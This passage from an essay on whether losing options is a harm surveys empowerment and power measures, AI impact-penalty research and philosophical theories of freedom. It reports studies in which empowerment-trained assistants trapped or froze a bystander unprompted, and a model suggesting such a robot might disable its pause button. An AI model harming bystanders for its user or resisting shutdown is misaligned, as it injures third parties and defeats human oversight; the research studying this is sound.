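The other choice is the horizon n. Klyubin and colleagues explain in the 2008 paper that the measure detects only features of the environment that the agent can reach within n steps. On an open square grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 61 squares within five steps, which gives 5.93 bits. A wall ten steps away doesn't change this figure, even if it surrounds the agent. A longer horizon can hide a temporary loss. If the caretaker unlocks Vera's four rooms an hour from now, Vera has lost one bit when measured over the next ten minutes but nothing when measured over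 the next day.

Different harms need different horizons. If someone closes the school Leila might have attended, she can still do almost everything she could have done that week, so we would need a horizon of several years to measure what she lost. But the number of possible action sequences over several years is astronomical, and so is the number of states we would have to tell apart.

### Other measures of lost options

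Researchers have used related measures to try to stop AI systems from causing unintended damage. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one called relative reachability. It compares how easily an agent can reach each possible state with how easily it could under a baseline, such as having done nothing, and adds up the losses. If a robot breaks a vase, it can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole, so it is penalized.

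Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2020. Their method gives the agent a set of test goals and measures how well it could pursue each one, instead of listing states. It penalizes an action according to how much the action changes these abilities, up or down, compared with doing nothing. Gains count because a system that suddenly becomes much more capable may also be dangerous.

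Heitzig and Potham (2026) observe in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that both methods measure what is possible for the AI agent, not what humans can do. This matters a lot if we want to use them to define harm. Suppose a robot locks four of Vera's eight rooms and keeps the keys. The robot can still enter all eight, so it has lost nothing, and relative reachability gives it no penalty for shutting her out. We could repeat the calculation from Vera's position, but we would need to know what she can do, which may be harder to find out.

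Turner and colleagues also defined a quantity, POWER, which they used to argue that many different goals give an agent reason to keep its options open. An agent's POWER is the reward it could obtain by acting optimally, averaged over a probability distribution of possible reward functions. Suppose that each of Vera's eight rooms is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to her, independently of the others. The best of eight rooms is then worth 0.89 on average and the best of four is worth 0.80, so locking four reduces her POWER by 0.09, because the room she wanted might be among them.

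The result depends on the distribution. If we had assumed that food is usually worth a lot and fire nothing, locking up the fires would have counted as almost no loss. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) calls such a distribution a known weak point of theorems about power-seeking. It instead measures what a person could guarantee no matter what an adviser said.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

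Heitzig and Potham designed their own measure specifically for human power. They begin with a list of goals a person might have, where a goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, and use a model of human behaviour to work out the probability V(g) that the person would attain each goal g if they pursued it. In the version from 2025, the person's power is then

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number greater than 1, usually 2, which gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has a power of log₂ k, just as with empowerment. The two measures differ in the dark corridor, where Vera has a one-half chance of reaching whichever room she wants. With ζ = 2, the sum is 8 × (½)² = 2, which gives her 1 bit.

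| Vera's situation | Empowerment | Power, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open rooms, lights on | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Four open rooms, lights on | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Eight open rooms, lights off | 2 bits | 1 bit |

In the later paper, Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a set of axioms. For example, relabelling the goals or adding a goal the person cannot reach should make no difference, and a person's power over two independent situations should be the sum of their power over each. They also say Sen's capability approach inspired the measure, but they avoid the list of fundamental capabilities that London and Heidari's model requires, because they think such a list is difficult to compile.

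In practice, Heitzig and Potham's measure differs from empowerment most in accounting for whether people can use their options to get what they want. Suppose someone rewires a lift so that every button takes passengers to a different floor from the one labelled. Each button still leads to exactly one floor, so the passengers' empowerment is unchanged. But a passenger who presses 5 to reach the fifth floor ends up elsewhere, so her power on the new measure drops sharply until she works out the wiring.

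*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example where maximising a person's empowerment leaves them unable to reach any of their goals. The person has three steps in which to pursue one of four goals. A robot can either let the person reach the goals or block all four and give them a board of seven switches. With the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each step. That makes eight choices per step, or 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. If the robot leaves the goals open, the person can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore choose the switches.

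Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole history here, while the original formula uses only what the agent senses at the end. Counting only final states would give 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 bits for the goals, so the robot would still make the same choice. The gap grows without limit as more switches are added.

The two measures also differ when there are no useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each and made every possible outcome a goal. Within each environment, they ranked the situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

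The example of the switches is convincing against empowerment, but the switches are worthless only because the list of goals doesn't include flipping them. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, but this doesn't prevent omissions, because many states can belong to the same goal. Someone still has to decide whether having the third switch up is a goal in its own right or just one of many ways a room can look. We had to make the same decision for empowerment when we chose which states to treat as different.

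The table compares the five measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Horizon | What it assumes about goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Distinguishable results of an agent's actions | A fixed number of steps | Nothing, once someone has described the states |
| Relative reachability | States that have become harder for the agent to reach than in the baseline | Usually no fixed limit, with states further away counting for less | Nothing, once someone has described the states |
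| Attainable utility preservation | Changes in how well the agent could pursue test goals | No fixed limit, with later rewards counting for less | A set of test goals, which can be random |
| POWER | The average reward from acting optimally | No fixed limit, with later rewards counting for less | A probability distribution over reward functions |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | Goals the person could attain, with more weight on reliable ones | No fixed limit, with goals attained later counting for less | A list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them |

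### Training assistants to empower their users

According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested in 2017 that robots should keep people's empowerment high, as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Empowerment is very hard to calculate exactly in large environments, so researchers have mostly trained assistants on approximations. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for the diversity of the states its user could end up in. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used the number of states another agent could reach. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) used learned representations of future states to extend the approach to more complex environments, again without trying to infer what the user wanted. Yang and colleagues accept that all three methods produce helpful assistants when they have only one person to help.

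Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot by rewarding it for increasing a simulated human's power. The human's goal is to reach a green square on a small grid, but the human is behind a locked door that only the robot can open. The robot has no information about the green square, and its reward treats every open square on the grid as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way so that the human could get through.

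A locked door is the ideal case for this kind of training, since opening it gives the human more options and costs nobody anything. Heitzig and Potham also used small mathematical models to work out what a robot trained this way would do in other situations. They found that it would not simply offer as many options as possible. People make more mistakes when they have more to choose from, so with k options the robot does best for the human at about

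k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the human picks the right option. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer about 19 options. On the model's assumptions, the human would then pick the one they wanted only 53% of the time, which many people would find too many options and too many mistakes. More worryingly, a robot that estimated its own help to be very valuable might disable its pause button, because a paused robot can't empower anyone.

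### The bystander

Yang and colleagues asked what happens to other people when an assistant empowers its user. They built a set of small simulated grids, called Disempower-Grid, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander want to reach the same square, and in some grids they have to pick up a key first. The two can share the square, so they aren't competing. Both follow a fixed path-planning program, while the assistant learns by trial and error and doesn't know either person's goal.

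Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance of the user's final states, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's final states. They measured the bystander's loss by estimating the bystander's empowerment and recording how much reward the bystander earned by reaching the goal. They compared both figures with those from an assistant that acted at random, and averaged the results over five training runs.

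| Grid | What the assistant could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Push and pull | Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into a hallway and left it there, trapping the bystander |
| Push only | Walk around and push boxes | It helped the user less than before, but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree |
| Move any box | Move boxes anywhere without being on the grid itself | The bystander lost empowerment |
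| Move and freeze | Move any box, or freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

The bystander lost out in all four grids, whichever objective the assistant had. In the first grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box, but it had no reason to, because its objective gave no weight to the bystander. It is more troubling that the assistant learned to freeze the bystander, since Yang and colleagues never rewarded it for freezing anyone. It learned to do so only because this increased the user's empowerment.

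They then generated 110 variations of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including some in which the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. All the variations had the same walls, the same boxes and a user who started out trapped in a corner, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in general. Yang and colleagues say that they designed the layouts by hand and that the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that a 2026 version of the study found the effect in 27–56% of procedurally generated environments.

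The method of estimating empowerment has limitations too. The program tries each of a person's possible first actions, lets everyone move at random after that, and records only the person's final position on the grid. Holding the key therefore adds nothing to their estimated empowerment, even in grids where they need it to earn a reward. The estimate also differs from true empowerment because it assumes random movement instead of using the best distribution of actions. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, warn that this shortcut can mislead when many actions lead to the same outcome. If 99 of a person's 100 actions leave her where she is and one takes her through a door, her empowerment is 1 bit, but the shortcut gives 0.08 bits. The error is probably much smaller on these grids, where people have only a few possible moves, and the fall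 in the bystander's reward doesn't depend on the estimate.

One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment and tested it on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than with the original assistant, but the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because the assistant's job is to help the user. Whether it is serious depends on how much of the user's original advantage came from trapping the bystander. For example, a nurse would have little reason to complain if her robot stopped blocking patients in their rooms, because she was never entitled to that advantage.

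Restricting what the assistant could do was less successful. When it could only push boxes, it couldn't undo its mistakes, so the user got less help and the bystander was no safer.

Adding up empowerment still allows an assistant to take away one person's options if another person gains enough. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 method limits such trades by giving each person a score of −2^(−W), where W is their power in bits, and adding up the scores. If the user and the bystander each have 1 bit, enough to choose between two goals, the total is −½ − ½ = −1. If the assistant then raises the user to 10 bits and takes away the bystander's only bit, the total falls to about −1.001, although the sum of their bits rises from 2 to 10. In this example, no gain for the user can make up for the bystander's loss. The locked-door experiment involved only one human, so it did not test this part of the method.

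### Using these measures to define harm

Yang and colleagues describe the assistants as harming the bystander. Most people would agree, and a welfare theorist can too, because the bystander lost reward as well as empowerment. To test the options view, we would need a grid where the assistant closes the hallway but the bystander's goal is on the near side of the box. The bystander could then reach fewer squares but would earn the same reward, like Ana, who takes the museum job as planned.

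We would also need a baseline. A random assistant is convenient for an experiment, but the bystander isn't entitled to the options they would have had with one. The bystander's complaint is stronger if we compare their position with what it would have been had the assistant stepped aside, because the user would have been just as well off. But that baseline depends on what the assistant ought to have done, which we can't determine by measuring options in bits.

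Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, which they take to be a proxy in turn for an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. The researchers who developed empowerment did not intend it as a definition of harm. A proxy can be very useful without being the thing we care about. Fever is a good sign of infection, but cooling the patient does not cure the infection. Salge and colleagues also accept that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that would leave it with little empowerment. If Vera wants to spend the afternoon reading in a small room at the end of the corridor, an assistant that maximised her empowerment would keep trying to get her back to the middle.

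In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) list reasons why influencing someone might be unethical, and they put removing options under agency, separately from harm. They note that the two would coincide if we defined harm as interference with a person's liberty. None of the measures justifies that definition. They measure how much someone has lost if we already think that losing options is a harm, and the results are sometimes hard to believe. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require that relabelling the goals makes no difference. If being in the burning room and being in the pantry are both on the list of goals, Vera loses exactly as much when she is locked out of the fire as when she is locked out of the pantry.

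## Options nobody would want

Economists encountered the problem of the burning room long before anyone measured empowerment. In standard economics, a set of options is worth as much as the option a person picks from it. By this measure, as Sen pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* (1987), a shopper who loses every option except the one she was going to buy is just as well off as before. Sen thought this left open whether she had lost any freedom. To answer that, economists needed a way to compare sets of options by how much freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting the options is the only way to do this that satisfies three modest-looking assumptions.

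### Why three axioms lead to counting

We write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ~ B if they offer the same, and A ≻ B if A offers more. The ranking has to be transitive, which means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms are:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
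- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: if z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare.

Let m, s and i be Ana's offers from the museum, the school and the insurance company, and let f be a job gutting fish. The sets {m} and {f} contain one option each, so the indifference axiom gives {m} ~ {f}.

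Adding the school to both sides of {m} ~ {f} gives {m, s} ~ {f, s}. Adding the fish job to both sides of {s} ~ {i} gives {f, s} ~ {f, i}. By transitivity, {m, s} ~ {f, i}, although the two pairs have no job in common. Any pair also ranks above any single job, because {m, s} ≻ {m} and {m} ties with every other single job.

For three options, we add the museum to both sides of {s, i} ≻ {s}, which gives {m, s, i} ≻ {m, s}. All sets of three tie, because we can turn any one into any other by swapping one option at a time. The same steps work for sets of any size. So Ana's former colleague would have reduced her freedom by the same amount if he had persuaded the museum to withdraw its offer instead.

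The indifference axiom is the hardest of the three to accept. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, calls it the key to the result, because weakening the other two doesn't help much. If adding a second option never reduces freedom but need not increase it, the only possible rankings are counting and a trivial one on which all sets offer the same freedom. If we also accept only half of independence, so that adding an option to both sets preserves their ranking but removing one might not, we can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of two, Ana loses no freedom when she goes from three offers to two. But none of these rankings depends on what the options are.

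The axiom has some merit, since a person with only one option has no choice, however good the option is. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about two patients whose insurance plans covered different hospitals. In one question, each plan covered a single hospital, one rated 80% for both staff and comfort and the other rated 60% for both. When asked who had more freedom of choice, 55% of respondents said the patients had the same amount, and 42% chose the patient with the better hospital. But 87% said this patient had the better plan.

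Many people therefore accept the axiom as a claim about freedom of choice, but almost nobody would accept it as a claim about what a patient has reason to want, which is the kind of claim a definition of harm needs. If the museum's offer were Ana's only one and somebody swapped it for the fish job, she would still have one option, so she would not have been harmed under a definition based on counting options.

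### Three terrible options

Sen objects that measuring freedom by counting options makes three terrible options equal to three excellent ones. In Foster's version of the example, one set contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and the other a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Replacing the first set's options with the second's, one at a time, never reduces freedom on this measure.

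A defender of counting can use a distinction from Sen's own lecture, between how much freedom someone has and how important that freedom is to their well-being. They could argue that the two sets offer equal freedom, but that the freedom matters far more in one case. This is a good defence of counting as a measure of freedom, but not as a way to identify harm, because harm is supposed to matter to the person who suffers it.

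Ferreira and colleagues' respondents seem to have drawn a similar distinction. They answered 15 questions comparing plans, and the researchers worked out which rule best fitted each person's answers. When judging freedom, 68% followed rules based mainly on the number of hospitals, compared with 16% when judging which plan was best overall.

One question compared a plan that covered two good hospitals with a larger plan that also covered a bad one, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort. Of the respondents, 55% said the larger plan offered more freedom, but only 25% thought it was better. Slightly more, 28%, preferred the smaller plan, perhaps because they feared the patient would choose the bad hospital by mistake.

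Respondents did give some weight to extra options. Of those who had the opportunity, 85% at least once preferred a plan that they thought offered more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that most people value freedom for its own sake, and report that a preference for flexibility doesn't explain the result. But real hospitals are sometimes full, and it is hard to keep people from thinking about that when they compare insurance plans.

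### Weighing options by what a person wants

The simplest repair is to use the person's actual preferences. Foster replaces the indifference axiom with one that ranks single options in the order the person prefers them. He also assumes that if an option is at least as good as each of two sets, it is at least as good as the two combined. He shows that these assumptions, together with the weaker versions of the other axioms, imply that sets are ranked by their best member alone. This solves the problem of the three terrible options, but it also means that Ana's loss no longer counts as harm, because the museum is still her best offer.

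Some economists have tried to account for both the quality and the number of options. One rule compares the best options and uses number only to break ties. Ana's best offer is the same before and after the call, but she has fewer offers, so under this rule she has lost something. But the rule gives strange results when the best options differ even slightly. If a recruiter destroyed all three of Ana's offers and replaced them with one she would rate 9.1, the rule would imply that she had gained freedom.

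In 1991, Sen proposed comparing the best option in one set with the best in the other, the second best with the second best, and so on. Ana's ratings go from 9, 7 and 3 to 9 and 7, so she has lost something. The recruiter's single offer beats her old best offer but leaves her with no second one, so this rule can't rank the two sets, which seems a more sensible answer. But the rule also counts any option in a given place as better than none, so someone who locks Vera out of the burning room still reduces her freedom. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* describes a more general difficulty with adding preferences to a ranking by freedom, which is that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom.

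The economist David Kreps suggested in 1979 that people might value options they wouldn't choose today because they may not know what they will want tomorrow. Foster gives the example of Kamala, who on some nights wants a film with lots of dancing and no fighting, and on others wants the opposite. She has to pick two films before she knows her mood. Whatever her mood, the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting make a better pair than two films in between. Her uncertainty explains why variety is useful, without any need to count the options.

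Kenneth Arrow later attached a probability to each set of preferences the person might have. A set of options is then worth the average value of its best option, as with POWER. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Ana keeps rating her offers at 9, 7 and 3, and a 5% chance that she comes to care mostly about pay and rates them at 5, 4 and 8. With all three offers, the average is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 = 8.95. Without the insurance job, it is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 5 = 8.80, so the call lowered the value of her options by 0.15 points.

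A welfare theorist can accept the whole calculation, because it bases an option's value only on the chance that the person will one day use it. If Ana is certain never to want the insurance job, the value of that option is zero.

The result also depends on which preferences we treat as possible. Foster shows that if the person can have only one set of preferences, we are back to ranking sets by their best member. If every logically possible set of preferences is equally likely, Arrow's method can lead back to counting options, because the person might want any of them, even a room on fire.

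### Reasonable preferences and different kinds of option

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that we count only the options a reasonable person might prefer. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the idea with fruit. A reasonable person might prefer a good apple to a good orange, or the orange to the apple, but would never prefer a rotten apple to a good one. So we count the good apple and the good orange and ignore the rotten apple. Ana's insurance job also counts, because it pays the most and some reasonable people care mainly about pay.

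Somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and unusual people may do badly out of the decision. Wall mentions a person who plans to live alone in the wild for years, which may be a valuable thing to do but is unlikely to appear on any standard list of important options. (He doubts that such cases matter much, since most of us choose from the ways of life our society already offers.)

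A harder question is why other people's preferences should make a loss bad for Ana. A reasonable person might love oysters, but a diner who hates them loses nothing of value when the restaurant runs out. What reasonable people want may be a good guide for a government that has to provide options for millions of strangers, but it is a much less natural way to judge whether Ana, whose preferences we know, has been harmed.

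Other economists have tried to measure how different the options are from each other. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe published a general theory of this kind in 2002. To apply their theory, we list the features that matter, give each one a weight, and add up the weights of the features that at least one option has.

Suppose Ana has a fourth offer, from a second insurance company much like the first. We give museum work, teaching and insurance work a weight of 1 each, and each particular employer a weight of 0.1. Her four offers are worth 3.4. If she loses one of the insurance companies, the total falls to 3.3, but if she loses the museum, it falls to 2.3. The method also explains why accepting a job while wearing a green hat isn't a new option, or is at most a trivial one.

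Survey respondents paid surprisingly little attention to the diversity of options. 73% said that a third hospital increased the patient's freedom when it was very similar to the two already in the plan, compared with 75% when it was clearly different. Respondents may have thought that even the similar hospital was different enough, since it was still another hospital.

Measuring the diversity of options doesn't exclude horrible ones. Being burned is very different from anything else that can happen in a room, so the option of being burned adds to diversity. Ferreira and colleagues describe a rule that counts only options that are different from each other and reasonable to want. This rule gets most cases right, but it again relies on a judgment about what is reasonable.

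### The prisoner who stops wanting to leave

If we ignored options a person doesn't want, we could remove a harm by changing what the person wants. Isaiah Berlin found this problem in a similar definition of freedom. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he had described people as unfree to the extent that others prevent them from doing what they want. He later realised that on this definition a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave, and a tyrant could free his subjects by training them not to want what he had forbidden. In 1969 Berlin withdrew the definition and said that freedom depends on which doors are open, whether or not a person wants to go through them.

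Suppose a prisoner rates life at home at 9 and life in his cell at 2. If we value his options by the best of them, locking the door lowers their value by 7 points. After twenty years inside, he has come to dread the outside world and rates the cell at 9 and home at 2, so locking the door no longer lowers the value of his options. Adaptive preferences like his cause the same trouble for simple theories of welfare, but the problem is worse for the options view because it was supposed to avoid it.

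If we ignore what people want, the prisoner is still unfree, but Vera also loses something when she can't get into the fire. The table shows how each method of valuing options deals with both problems, assuming Ana would never have taken the insurance job.

| How we value the options | Ana loses the insurance job | Vera can't get into the fire | A prisoner who wants to stay can't leave |
|---|---|---|---|
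| Number | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Best option by actual preference | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Best option, averaged over possible future preferences | No loss | No loss, unless she might come to want it | Loss only if he might want to leave |
| What a reasonable person might want | Loss | No loss | Loss |
| Diversity | Loss | Loss | Loss |

Measuring options by reasonable preferences is the only approach that gives the right answer about both Vera and the prisoner. But it replaces the prisoner's own wishes with other people's, so it requires a view about what is worth wanting.

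Another possibility is to measure the prisoner's loss by the preferences he had when he arrived. This gives the right answer if prison broke his spirit, but people also change their minds for good reasons. If someone locks the convent gate on a nun who once loved parties, it would be odd to measure her loss by how much she used to enjoy them.

Berlin didn't think all options were equally important either. In a footnote to the lecture, he said that the extent of a person's freedom depends partly on how much their options matter to their plans, and on how much they and their society value those options. He thought nobody could combine these considerations into an exact measure. He was probably right, but that means his account of freedom doesn't determine which losses of options are harms.

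### Freedom as such

The philosopher Ian Carter argues in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom has value as such, in addition to the value of being free to do particular things. This gives a reason to count unwanted options, whatever they are like. Intropi's *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* summarises the main arguments. One is that people seem to care about freedom itself. A prisoner who is suddenly released is delighted to be free, and not only because he can now visit the seaside. Another is that we don't know what we will want in future, so we have reason to want more freedom in general. Carter accepts that freedom can also have bad effects, but thinks its value usually outweighs them.

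Carter's argument from ignorance resembles an argument for having money. Ten pounds is useful to someone who doesn't know what she will need next week, but a voucher for one particular thing is worthless to someone who will never want it and can't sell it. The argument gives a good reason to protect people's freedom in general, when nobody can tell which parts of it will matter. It doesn't show that Ana lost anything, because we assumed she would never have taken the job.

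Many philosophers deny that freedom as such is valuable. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, describes a view that Raz found in the work of Dworkin and Rawls. On this view, people who praise liberty really care about something else, such as justice, or about a list of particular liberties. Raz rejects this view but thinks it raises a fair question: if freedom as such matters, why does religious freedom matter more than the freedom to be cruel to animals?

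Charles Taylor made a similar point in 1979 by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had very few traffic lights. If we counted only the acts restricted by traffic lights and the ban on religion, Albania might come out as the freer country, because Londoners had to stop at lights several times a day, while most people went to church at most once a week.

Matthew Kramer, who agrees with Carter, distinguishes the value an option has because of its content from the value it has simply as a freedom. Religious freedom has far more of the first kind than the freedom to drive through a junction without stopping. This answers Raz's question, but the second kind of value then explains very little. If it is large enough to explain why anyone should mind losing a job they didn't want, then losing the freedom to torture dogs is a serious loss even to a person who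 would never want to do it.

Intropi explains the value of unwanted options by their effect on our attitudes. He starts from a theory of welfare on which an achievement is good for someone only if they endorse it, and from Serena Olsaretti's argument that people are less likely to endorse things they have no choice about. For example, someone whose relatives lock her in with them at Christmas may come to despise the gathering, even if she would happily have stayed with the door open. So the freedom to leave can be valuable even to someone who doesn't want to leave.

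Olsaretti pointed out a difficulty with extending her argument this way. If the guest doesn't know that the door is locked, she will enjoy Christmas just as much. Intropi answers that people usually know which options they have, and that a liberal state shouldn't deceive them. This is a reasonable answer in political philosophy, but it doesn't help when losing an option doesn't change how the person feels about what she chose, as with Ana, who likes the museum no less after the call.

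Intropi also accepts that the argument doesn't cover every option. Most people, for example, would still be glad to be alive even if they couldn't kill themselves. He therefore turns to a different argument, that alternatives are useful as evidence of what people value. If a man exercises every day when he could have stayed in bed watching television, we have more reason to think he values exercise. That is true, but the evidence is valuable mainly to other people. Taking away the man's television might make it harder for the government to know what he thinks of exercise, but this would not harm him.

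### Repugnant options

Raz would not count the freedom to torture dogs at all. He holds that autonomy is valuable only if people use it to pursue something good, and that it "requires only the availability of morally acceptable options". On this view, preventing people from doing evil doesn't damage their autonomy in any way that matters.

Raz treats worthless options similarly. In an example Wall discusses, a man wants to count pebbles on a beach. Raz thinks the man must believe there is something good about counting them, and since there isn't, being able to do it is of no use to him.

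Wall largely agrees but makes two qualifications. The man might gain something simply from getting what he wants, and having a worthless option can also help someone who turns it down. If all but one of a person's options are good, deliberately rejecting the bad one may make their choice more fully their own. Wall cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks people who choose for themselves are responsible for what they don't do as well as what they do. But Wall doubts that adding more worthless options does much for someone who already has plenty of good ones.

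Wall disagrees with Raz more sharply about immoral options. His example is Bernard Williams's version of the life of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, and Gauguin could never justify it to them. But Wall thinks the option to leave still matters to Gauguin's autonomy, because he has already devoted so much of himself to his art. It may even be a vital option for him. Wall doesn't think this gives Gauguin a claim on anyone to make it possible, since nobody has a claim to wrong other people.

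Suppose Gauguin's brother hides Gauguin's ticket until the ship has sailed. On Wall's view, the brother has set back one of Gauguin's interests, so he may have harmed Gauguin, even if he was right to hide the ticket for the children's sake. On a moral baseline, the brother did no harm unless he withheld something he owed Gauguin. Wall's description seems better, because Gauguin has lost the work he cared about most, whether or not he should have had the chance to do it.

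The example is less effective against Raz's claim about entirely bad options. Gauguin wants to leave so that he can paint, and Wall himself says that Gauguin is pursuing something good in a bad way. Someone who wants to torture dogs for fun isn't pursuing anything good, so Wall's argument gives us no reason to think that he loses anything valuable when we stop him. He might gain some autonomy by rejecting the idea, but, as Wall notes, people always have opportunities to choose badly.

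### A child's open future

All of this is hard to apply to children, because nobody knows which options they will want. Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. A six-year-old can't yet exercise the right to choose a career or a religion, but her parents can violate it by closing off the choices before she is old enough to make them. He discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Feinberg pointed out that a child educated only for Amish farming will find it practically impossible to become an engineer or a physician.

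Kreps's approach suits children better than adults, since a child might come to want a wide range of things. It also doesn't require keeping every option open. A school that teaches reading, mathematics and science prepares its pupils for most of the lives they might plausibly want, even if it leaves out skills few of them would use, such as gutting fish.

In 2003 Claudia Mills objected that no upbringing can keep a child's future open in the way Feinberg's phrase suggests. Parents have to choose some activities over others. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day from the age of five has a chance of becoming a soloist, but almost none of becoming an Olympic gymnast. If she spends an hour a day on each, she will probably become neither. We can't decide between these childhoods by counting the options they leave, and any other method has to treat some options as more important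 than others.

Joseph Millum argued in 2014 that the rights adults have over their own lives don't support the right that Feinberg derived from them. An adult's right to choose her career means that other people may not interfere with her choice, but it doesn't entitle her to have had violin lessons as a child.

Schooling is a further complication, because it closes options while it lasts. A ten-year-old who has to be in a classroom can't spend the morning fishing. Wall answers that we should give priority to a person's autonomy across their whole life, which justifies fewer options at ten for the sake of better ones at thirty.

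Suppose Eli leaves school at fourteen, becomes a farmer and enjoys it. He would have come back to the farm even if he had finished school and gone to university, so unlike Leila, he didn't learn to want less. Nobody could have known this when he was fourteen, so his parents took a risk with his future, and Feinberg would say they violated his right to an open future. But by the time Eli is sixty, it is hard to name anything he missed. The right to an open future is a good reason not to gamble with a child's options, but it would be just as good a reason if harm were only a matter of welfare.

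### Ana's insurance job

Ana isn't fourteen, and we have assumed that nothing would have changed her mind. Wall's point about turning options down is the most promising explanation of what she lost. The insurance company offered her the most money, so by refusing she would have given up a higher salary to do the work she loved. After her former colleague's call, she turned down only the school, which would have paid her less than the museum.

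Some people would care about losing an option they would have turned down. Ana might have been proud to choose the museum over the money, much as the hunger striker wants to refuse food that she could have eaten. In that case, the colleague took away something she valued. But a desire theorist can agree, since he prevented a choice she wanted to make. To separate the two views, we have to imagine that she would have deleted the insurance company's email without a second thought. By a simple count, she would still have lost one option, but she would also have lost one if the email had offered her a job gutting fish.

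## Consent obtained by manipulation

Suppose Ana's former colleague had left all three of her job offers alone but falsely told her that the museum was about to close. She believes him, turns down the museum job, which she rates at 9, and takes the teaching job at the school, which she rates at 7. The welfare view now implies that he harmed her, because she ends up in a worse job, while the option-reduction definition seems to imply that he did not, because she could still have accepted any of the three offers when she decided.

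*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) uses the familiar example of a gunman who says "Your money or your life!" Before the threat, his victim, Rebecca, could have kept both. Now she can hand over her wallet or risk being shot, and handing it over may be rational. The robber has removed an option without interfering with her reasoning, while Ana's colleague did the reverse. Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), draws the same contrast when he writes that manipulation "does not interfere with a person's options" but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". He therefore makes independence a separate condition of autonomy.

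The problem matters most where one person needs another's consent. Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020), a collection of experiments, describes a researcher, Dr P, who wants to test whether men are innately better than women at mathematics. He asks Deborah to do a maths quiz while he scans her brain. She says she will take part only if the research serves an important cause, such as curing a serious illness. Dr P knows she would refuse if he told her the truth, so he says he is studying Alzheimer's disease, and she agrees. Deborah could have refused at any point without consequence.

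### Bypassing, tricking and pressing

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Most theories treat it as a way of bypassing reason, a kind of trickery, or a kind of pressure.

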